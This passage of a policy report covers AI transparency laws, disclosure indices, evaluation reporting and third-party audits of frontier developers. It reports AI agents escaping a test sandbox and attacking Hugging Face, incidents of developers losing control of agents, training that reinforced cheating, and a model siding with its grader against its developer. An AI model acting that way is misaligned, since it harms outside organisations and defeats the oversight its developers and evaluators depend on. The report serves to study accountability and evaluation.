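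More seriously, a developer can comply with SB 53 by writing just a short paragraph under each heading. The law may also discourage ambitious promises, since it penalises a company for breaking its own framework but sets no minimum for what the framework must contain. Suppose one developer promises ten safety tests and completes nine, while another promises three and completes all of them. The first has done three times as much testing but is the only one to have broken the law. Audits against a company's own framework would strengthen this incentive by making broken promises easier to detect. State standards like those California recommended in November would reduce the problem by setting a minimum.

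Trade secrets justify some redactions but explain few of the gaps in the table. A rival could learn something from a developer's training methods or unreleased tests, but the evaluator's name, the evaluator's fee, its staff's former jobs and the developer's right to edit the report would be almost no help in building a model.

Finally, technical rules can go out of date within a few years. If more efficient methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with 10²⁵ in a little over three years, and SB 53 would not cover the newer model. Requirements for particular tests could become outdated even faster, as models learn to pass them. New York's financial regulator has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements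 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it may be able to update some details without a new law. Legislators could leave test methods to a regulator in this way and write the questions about evaluators into the statute, since readers will want to know who paid for a test whichever methods are in use.

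## How much developers disclose now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose, using 100 indicators worth one point each. It came out in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, so it mostly shows what companies publish by choice. It was the third edition of the scorecard that Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers to report against. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35.

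The team asked 23 companies to report on every indicator, and seven did. It wrote reports for six others from public documents and left out the rest, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, which declined to take part. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

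Several indicators concern testing:

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of ability tests, at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the ability tests | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| How well its safety measures work | 3 |
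| Outside parties it contracted to evaluate risks | 5 |

Almost every company published test scores, but hardly any published what an outsider would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers couldn't tell how much of a score came from memorization. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies say more about abilities than risks because good scores help sell a model, while disclosing a risk could help someone sue the company.

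A company's customers may also affect how much it discloses. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, compared with about 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask for more information. But Amazon, one of the four that sell mainly to businesses, scored only 39.

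The Index asks which outside parties a company contracted to evaluate risks. It also asks how companies pay the people who produce training data and the owners of licensed data, but none of its 100 one-line definitions covers what a company paid its outside evaluators, how it chose them or whether it could edit their findings. Northlight could therefore score well on evaluation by naming Plumb, even if it left out almost everything else in Plumb's note.

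Ten companies disclosed none of the main figures for the environmental costs of training their models. Meta was an exception. It reported 1,999 tonnes of greenhouse gases based on the local grids, and zero after accounting for its clean energy purchases. This handled the framing problem in Google's carbon figure well, because a reader who disagrees with one method can use the other figure.

### Why the fall from 58 to 41 is hard to interpret

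Of the 100 indicators used in 2025, nine were unchanged from 2024, 55 were new, and 36 were derived from old ones, often with stricter requirements. For example, a company could get a point in 2024 for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that disclosed exactly the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

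The set of companies also changed. Nine appeared in both editions, and their average fell by only five or six points. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. About two-thirds of the 17-point fall therefore comes from the change in companies. Among the nine, Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, while IBM gained 31 and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gained 16.

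Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts in. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Staff can supply information that outsiders would never find, such as how the company organises its teams. To see whether the seven were also more open in general, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something public, such as a change log or downloadable weights. The seven averaged 4.6 out of 6 and the others 3.5. The seven seem somewhat more open, but by much less than one would infer from the total scores.

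Comparing 2024 with 2025 is complicated because Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from the Stanford research centre CRFM, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

Even a careful search for public information misses a lot. For the six companies that didn't write reports, the team used both human searchers and an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4, and people checked everything the agent found. On an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found information the humans had missed, and on eight the humans found information the agent had missed. The 2023 edition, which also relied on public information, probably overlooked some disclosures too.

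The specific facts that companies stopped publishing are better evidence of a decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but not in 2025. Meta stopped stating how many chips it used and gave only the type of chip and the total hours. Some companies clearly became more secretive, but the drop in the Index's average score greatly exaggerates the change. The project's website lists no edition after 2025, so the Index can't yet show what the new state laws have changed.

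A company can also score a point without giving readers the information. Under the scoring rules in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, a company can get the point for payments to data owners by saying that its contracts forbid disclosure, and the point for labour practices by saying that it doesn't know what they are. Rewarding candour is reasonable, but readers still don't learn what data workers earn.

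The Index discloses its own ties to companies at length. Its host at Stanford has partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer. After Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, he had no further role in the project, and a colleague reviewed his work. Wan and colleagues state that the partnerships did not affect the scores. Readers can partly check this, because the team publishes each company's answers with the reason for every point. IBM's score can also be explained without the partnership, since almost all its answers closely follow the sample answers that the team sent to companies.

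### What reports leave out about evaluators

*Audit Cards* comes much closer to addressing the questions about money and access that the Index leaves out. It turned recommendations from 25 papers on AI evaluation into a template with three principles that apply throughout a report and six kinds of information to include. The paper then scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, giving 2 for a comprehensive disclosure, 1 for a minimal one and 0 for none. It also checked which of 21 laws, standards and company policies required or recommended each disclosure.

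| Part of the template | What the report should explain | Average score, out of 2 | Frameworks that include it, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Why the evaluator chose these methods and measures | 1.10 | 11 |
| Assumptions | How the test relates to real-world outcomes, and which threat models it uses | 0.56 | 7 |
| Limitations | What makes the findings less reliable or less general | 1.30 | 10 |
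| Auditor identity | Expertise, track record and background | 0.75 | 11 |
| Scope | What the test covers, and when its results expire | 1.25 | 15 |
| Procedures | How the test works and what its scores mean | 1.15 | 13 |
| Access and resources | Access to the model, time, computing power and funding | 0.35 | 2 |
| Integrity | How evaluators were chosen and paid | 0.15 | 8 |
| Review | Independent checks, contact details and a way to correct errors | 1.10 | 16 |

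No report got full marks for access or integrity. Three reports, two from Google and one from Cohere, got one point each for integrity, but even these mostly described arrangements with the people who provided human comparisons, not with the evaluators.

Seven of the 20 reports came from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and government AI institutes), and none of the seven got a point for integrity. Readers could therefore infer little about an evaluator's terms from its independence, though the evaluator could have disclosed those terms itself. METR's practice has since improved a lot, as its 2026 note on Mythos 5.1 shows.

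These gaps may exist partly because evaluators write mainly for each other. One of the ten experts the researchers interviewed said that report writers often leave out details about evaluators because they lack time or think the technical details are enough evidence of quality. Others said that policymakers have little time for the reports and read them only at a high level. Privacy may be another reason, but the template lets evaluators describe their staff's backgrounds anonymously and as a group.

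None of the reports said when its results would stop applying, even though developers keep changing their models. An evaluator could write, for example, "These results no longer apply if the developer trains the model further or gives it new tools." Without such a sentence, a developer can keep citing a favourable result long after the model has changed.

The reports date from October 2023 to February 2025, so their scores describe an earlier generation of documents. The survey of frameworks is also out of date, because it used a draft of Europe's code of practice and an American executive order that is no longer in force, and it predates the Californian, New York and Illinois laws. The scale is coarse, since a sentence on limitations and a decent paragraph could both get 1.

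### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google against the template

The latest report from each of the three companies in that survey shows where they differed. "Partial" means a score of 1 and "full" means a score of 2.

| | Anthropic, Claude 3 card (October 2024) | OpenAI, o3-mini card (January 2025) | Google, Gemini 1.5 paper (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Partial | Partial | Partial |
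| Assumptions | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Limitations | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Auditor identity | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Scope | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Procedures | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Access and resources | Missing | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity | Missing | Missing | Partial |
| Review | Partial | Partial | Full |

Google's paper had the highest average of all 20 reports, at 1.44, but Google's card for Gemma 2, published the same month, averaged only 0.56. One good report is therefore weak evidence that a company is generally open. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that Google didn't disclose which outside parties it had contracted to evaluate risks, while Anthropic and OpenAI did.

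Anthropic's September 2026 card discloses much more than its 2024 card, at least about the RNA test, whose scope and procedures it covers thoroughly. It still falls short on integrity because it gives no payment terms for Dyno's work. METR's note on the same model does explain METR's terms, so a single score for the whole card would hide a large difference between the two outside contributions.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has separate sections for outside testers, so readers can easily see who tested the model. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra covers much of the information that belongs under access in the template, so readers may need the evaluator's report as well as the developer's.

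A long system card can include little about outside testing. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted 122 pages in Claude 4's system card, of which 36 covered the most serious risks and about two covered external evaluations. Page counts are a crude measure, but two pages leave little room for several evaluators' methods, findings and terms.

### Scores without their settings

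People often see a model's score on a leaderboard or in a blog post, without the system card. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that monitors how well such scores are documented. The tool covers 101,843 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

The tool traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH" to the advanced part of MATH-500, a version of that benchmark, in a collection run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

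The tool also checks for the basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as the prompt, the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the settings and the developers gave none. Documentation for the median benchmark contained only 10.7% of the information that Ghosh and colleagues looked for.

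For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported a score, so readers had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings could explain many of these differences, but readers can't check this unless the organisations publish their settings.

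These figures probably understate somewhat how much developers disclose. The tool takes its results from a shared database, which people fill partly by converting files from common testing software. If a developer published its prompt only on page 90 of a PDF, the database could easily lack it. The 10.7% also depends on how much information Ghosh and colleagues decided to ask for. Still, someone comparing thousands of scores can make little use of a setting that is hard to find.

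### More recent assessments

Newer rankings suggest the order of the companies is still changing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its relatively strong transparency. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with various outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and Mistral came last. These grades combine disclosure with safety practices, research and governance, so a company could move up without publishing more.

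Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) looks at what companies publish about the effects of their models after release. The Partnership is a nonprofit whose members include AI companies. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the Partnership's staff reviewed more than 150 documents from or about 13 providers for practices such as sharing usage data, supporting research on social effects and reporting incidents. Progress was uneven, and the Partnership warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly favour private disclosure.

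Under Europe's code of practice, the most detailed reports go to the AI Office rather than the public. All the measurements described here count mainly what the public can see. A developer that sends regulators a thorough account of its tests and publishes a short summary could therefore score lower than before, even though it discloses more in total. The lower score would still be correct for a researcher or customer who can't read the private version.

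### What a disclosure score can't show

A scorer usually checks whether a developer has answered a question, not whether the answer is true. If Northlight paid Plumb $180,000 and reported a fee of $80,000, it would get the same score as if it had reported the true fee. *Audit Cards* acknowledges this weakness and notes that other fields deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and sometimes legal action.

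Like STREAM's grades, these scores don't measure the quality of the test. *Audit Cards* would give full marks for review to a report that said nobody had reviewed it and explained why. An evaluator who sends a model 50 prompts in an afternoon and documents every detail would score higher on access and resources than one who spends six weeks with full access and writes only "We had sufficient access," even though the second evaluator probably learned far more about the model.

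What matters most to a particular reader may also not be visible in the totals. The Index gives one point for naming a web crawler and one for naming outside risk evaluators, so a company that started naming its crawler and stopped naming its evaluators would keep the same total. Readers interested in evaluation therefore need the individual answers.

Low scores are more informative than high ones. If a developer doesn't publish its prompts, outsiders can't repeat the test exactly, even if the test was good.

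## Whether disclosure lets outsiders check and challenge developers

A developer could get a perfect disclosure score without giving anyone the means to act on what it disclosed. To challenge a published claim, an outsider has to find, understand and test it, and needs somewhere to send an objection. The developer must also answer the objection or face some consequence for ignoring it.

Imagine that Northlight's next system card states, "Our safeguards block 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks." Ines, who runs a two-person security firm that advises hospitals, would have good reason to check this. She could get stuck at any of the five steps:

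1. *Finding the claim*: The sentence is on page 140 of a PDF. Northlight's launch post mentions only its "strongest protections yet", so Ines may never learn that there is a figure to check.
2. *Understanding it*: The card doesn't describe the requests. If they were blunt demands for malware, the 99% reveals little about an attacker who splits the job into ten innocent-looking questions.
3. *Testing it*: Ines tries 40 requests of the subtler kind and gets help with six before Northlight suspends her account for breaking its terms of use. Six is far too many to blame on luck if the true rate is 1%, but Northlight can reply that its own test used different requests.
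4. *Objecting*: The card gives an email address, because SB 53 requires a means of contact, but nobody at Northlight has to read what arrives there.
5. *Getting an answer*: Northlight thanks her for the feedback and leaves the figure in the card. No regulator or customer asks about it.

If each step stopped only one challenge in five, about a third would survive all five steps, since 0.8⁵ is roughly 0.33. But if one step stops every challenge, none will succeed however much the other steps improve. Publishing the test requests would help Ines understand and test the claim, but nobody would have to read the message she sends about it.

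In practice, researchers also have trouble testing developers' claims. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, based on a review of seven companies' policies, explains that companies can restrict the accounts researchers need, and that many block certain requests or limit what their models can do. It attributes some of these limits to companies wanting to stop researchers from finding problems. The same limits also stop attackers, so a company can have a good reason for a filter that makes its claims hard to check.

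### Seeing a system without power over it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that being able to see a system does not mean being able to hold it to account. They list ten limits of transparency, several of which apply directly to system cards. Disclosure has little effect if the people who see a problem have no power over those who could fix it, and may only make the people who see it cynical. A company can release so much material that readers miss what matters. Transparency also relies on individuals having the time and expertise to read everything and act on it. Seeing inside a system at one moment may not explain how it behaves, especially if it keeps changing.

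Ananny and Crawford want people to examine the institutions and workers around the code as well as the code itself, and to ask who has the power to change the system. In Northlight's case, this means asking both how the company calculated the 99% figure and who could make the company correct it. Ananny and Crawford don't conclude that companies should keep secrets.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) offers some evidence on how often developers respond to outsiders. The researchers reviewed 449 evaluation reports published since March 2023 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. They identified 1,120 findings and classed 211 as possible hazards under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these 211, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no public record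 of the developer making a specific and proportionate change in response. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Developers may have acted on some of the findings in the 86%. A response counted only if the company documented it publicly and credited the finding, so a quiet fix looks the same as no fix. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that developers sometimes act on private reports, since OpenAI supplied a safer variant before release. But an outsider who can't tell a quiet fix from inaction doesn't know whether to keep pressing, which is itself a failure at the last step.

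### Published promises and the courts

Disclosure can give outsiders some of the power they lack, because a published promise gives them grounds for action if it turns out to be false. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on this. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said the incident hadn't affected customer data, but Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but someone who read only OpenAI's statement would have got the wrong impression.

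Officials could do more about this than Ines could. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California then opened an investigation and subpoenaed the company. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

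These are allegations, and the two incident totals may be based on different definitions of an incident. The penalties could also be small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 53 or so undisclosed incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be about $265,000. But the court could count violations differently, and the state is also seeking court orders and any profits from the alleged violations.

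Bonta sued under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The attack on Hugging Face fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A company that volunteers information may be helping a prosecutor, which gives companies a reason not to disclose. Requiring every developer to report such incidents would at least remove the advantage of staying silent.

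A promise also has to be specific enough for someone to show that the developer broke it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks against established practice in risk management. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Many commitments were so vague that readers couldn't predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of this vagueness.

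### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed safeguard

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which requires special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without those safeguards.

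The group's evidence came largely from OpenAI's publications. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the company's cyber safeguards as a way to "impede and disrupt threat actors". They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations, acting against accounts and verifying some users' identities. All of these mainly protect against people who misuse the model. Critics could compare this list with the framework and see that something appeared to be missing.

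OpenAI replied that the critics had misread the framework, though it conceded the wording was "ambiguous". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes the company as saying that the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown this ability in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

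Both sides can cite the system card. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But a model can improve and still fall short of a threshold, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in another test of multi-stage attacks, run by the evaluator Irregular.

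OpenAI also applied two different burdens of proof. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of ability. For autonomy, it concluded that the model fell short, even though its tests were only proxies. If it had applied the same caution to autonomy, it might have had to add the safeguards. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked the relevant autonomy, and that it should have clarified the wording before the release.

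Disclosure worked well here up to a point. Critics found the claim, understood it and got a substantive answer within days. But they couldn't run OpenAI's internal tests of autonomy, and they had no right to a ruling on their complaint. They also couldn't find out whether anyone was considering it, because the attorney general's office told Nolan it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

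### Gemini 2.5 Pro and a late report

A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro required much less expertise, because it was about dates. Google released the model to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a six-page model card 22 days later, on 16 April. A longer report followed at the end of April. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other companies had promised to be open about how they assess their models' risks and whether outsiders such as governments take part.

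In August 2025, *Time* magazine reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking this promise. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, organised the letter. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers. It had earlier defended the missing card by calling the March release experimental.

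Anyone could verify the delay, but the Seoul commitments were voluntary and set no exact deadline. The letter's signatories could embarrass Google but had no regulator to complain to. Their letter can't have prompted the report, which Google had published four months earlier, though criticism in the spring may have sped it up. SB 53 now requires a report by the time of release, but a developer could still dispute whether an "experimental" model counts as released.

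### AVERI's sealed test of a Google model

AVERI's work with Google DeepMind in August 2026 was much narrower than an audit, though some accounts describe it as one. AVERI tested one small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to try out a method for keeping each side's secrets from the other. Normally, the evaluator has to send its questions to the developer, because developers almost never hand over a model's weights.

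The pilot used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. According to MINT Research, both parties first approved the code that would run in the enclave. They could redact trade secrets from their own code, but the redacted parts could use only approved operations, none of which could send data over the network. The model's weights and AVERI's questions then entered the enclave encrypted. The questions came from an unpublished reserve held by MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

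*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) claims on Google's behalf that the company "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The joint technical report gives good evidence for this, but also important exceptions. Google left in some proprietary code that AVERI couldn't fully inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Google's own services also sign and verify the record of which code ran. Outsiders therefore still have to trust Google for part of the proof that it can't see the prompts.

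AVERI gave the pilot's results to Google in a confidential report, and neither published a score, so the public learned nothing about how safe the model was. If the model did badly, readers don't know what Google changed. The pilot could help with the contamination problem, since developers can't train on questions they never see. But outsiders can't challenge the result of a sealed test unless someone publishes it.

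OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges early funding from Google for the software that ran the test, and long-term support from Coefficient Giving. The term "frontier-class" is generous for a model that Google had promoted a year earlier as the fastest and cheapest in its family. The enclave needed only one graphics processor, but the largest models would need many.

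### The argument for confidential audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that public reports can't be enough, however good they are. They leave out confidential details, and readers can rarely tell from them whether a developer softened or withheld an unfavourable finding. The paper therefore recommends giving auditors deep access to training processes, governance records and staff.

The attack on Hugging Face supports this argument. Thorsten Holz, a computer scientist writing in *Science*, credits the laboratories with reporting that their models had compromised other organisations' systems, but points out that nobody outside could discover, reproduce or verify what happened (Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*). If Bonta's figures are right, it took a state investigation to learn of more than 50 other incidents, which even careful reading would not have revealed.

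Testing a finished model would probably have missed the problem too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the incident arose much earlier in development, and that some of the worst risks come from models a company uses only internally. Apollo wants outsiders to examine versions of a model saved at different points in training, then the training data, and finally how the developer responded to warning signs.

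Apollo tested saved versions from one training run of OpenAI's o3. In a scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with its grader against the developer's preferences 40% of the time, and a later one did so 87% of the time. This shows that training can change such behaviour a great deal. Apollo is concerned that bad behaviour could appear midway and that further training could then hide it, so a test of the final model might miss it. The result is weaker evidence for that concern, because here the behaviour became more common.

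Audits can't yet rule out determined deception by a developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four assurance levels, the lowest of which describes the best current practice. It recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors use more non-public information and rely less on what the company says. Auditors could exclude significant deception only at the highest level, which nobody yet has the technology or organisation to reach. The paper also suggests a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

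People who would benefit from more audits made much of this case. The paper's lead author runs AVERI, and its co-authors include staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce. Apollo intends to carry out the training assessments it proposes. Their argument that the public can't see enough is still convincing, because it doesn't depend on who does the auditing.

### When access produces little evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a useful warning. Suppose a developer, Northlight, claims that its monitors cover every internal use of its models, and lets an outside reviewer, Plumb, work in its office for a month. If Plumb reads the documents that Northlight's staff recommend and finds nothing wrong, it has had plenty of access but learned little about the claim. If Plumb picks 200 internal uses at random and finds that all of them were monitored, it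 can say with 95% confidence that the monitors miss no more than about 1.5% of internal uses.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends roughly this approach, in which evaluators would try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer and report publicly on the outcome. Apollo also warns that placing evaluators inside companies "may not amount to much" if they lack resources or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

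Companies can also decide which questions an evaluator may ask. After the attack on Hugging Face, three investigators working for METR spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. According to MINT Research, the scope the investigators had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training and how OpenAI could address it. OpenAI wrote in its own account that an earlier training run had reinforced complex cheating. The public therefore had independent evidence of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's explanation of why. Readers do at least know about the exclusion, which is the kind of term evaluators should disclose under AEF-1.

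Outsiders also cannot hold a company to an informal pledge of access. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for outside evaluators. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and their investigations, but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled a different commitment, made under the White House Accord, and did not mention the earlier pledge. Mowshowitz hopes they are a first step towards full access. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, raises similar doubts about whether Anthropic's arrangements will create meaningful oversight.

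Both sides have a point, and their proposals are fairly compatible. Without confidential access, outsiders could not check the most serious claims about training and internal use. But if the company chooses the questions and decides whether to act on the answers, an audit could merely make its claims more credible. Belfer Center compares AI evaluators with overseers of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up. For example, a rule could require Northlight to answer each serious finding within 30 days and to let Plumb check the repair.

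### What employees can tell an evaluator

Evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk to them, as METR did in its autumn study of Anthropic. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

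The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Nobody can judge who is right without seeing the communications and the policies. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, such as security weaknesses, and an employee could mishandle them even while trying to help an evaluator. But the dismissals could make other employees more cautious whichever account is correct. Suppose METR asks an engineer a general question about monitoring. She knows a monitor failed last month but isn't sure she may mention it, so her safest answer is short and vague. METR would then miss the failure even with all the access in its contract.

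A written agreement could reduce this uncertainty by listing what staff may share with the evaluator and whom to ask about the rest. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to officials or within the company, but not those who report them to a private evaluator. The developer could therefore also promise in the agreement not to punish anyone for answering the evaluator's questions in good faith.

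### People and countries without evaluators

Someone harmed by an AI system usually needs different evidence than a regulator does. A man who followed a chatbot's dangerous medical advice has to show what it told him, which version he used, and perhaps what the company knew about the fault. An average score in a system card can't establish what happened in his conversation, though it might show that the company had seen the problem before.

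Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) write in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that even claimants with a strong case often settle or lose because the decisive facts are inside proprietary models, platform logs and protected databases. Companies resist handing over this evidence, for instance by disputing its value. Claimants may also lack the money and expertise to analyse any records they receive. Confidential audits wouldn't solve this unless courts or claimants could use the auditors' findings.

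Auditors may not examine the harm in question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. If audits check only for catastrophic risks, a company could pass every one while its model gives bad advice about benefits or treats some dialects worse than others. The people affected would find it harder to complain about a product that had passed an independent audit.

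Small organisations have some expertise that individuals lack, but few resources. Ines could perhaps design a better test of Northlight's filters than a large evaluator, because she knows how criminals attack hospitals. But she can't afford months of testing or a legal dispute over her suspended account. A research account with a right of appeal would cost Northlight little and let her complete the testing step.

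Countries face a similar problem. Adan and colleagues studied the roles that all ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes played in three joint tests. For a 2025 exercise on AI agents, researchers from Kenya, the only African member, wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models.

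Kenya's researchers had done only annotation in earlier work, so designing tasks was progress, and they got credit as co-authors. But the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and set the framework for the tests. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power.

Singapore, which is better resourced, has been able to lead joint exercises and take part in Google's sealed pilot, using its own private questions about harms in Singapore. Adan and colleagues argue that other countries need control over the priorities, methods, publication and continuity of their work, as well as access. With both, Kenyan researchers could rerun their phishing tasks whenever a developer released a new model, and publish the results without waiting for another country to organise an exercise.
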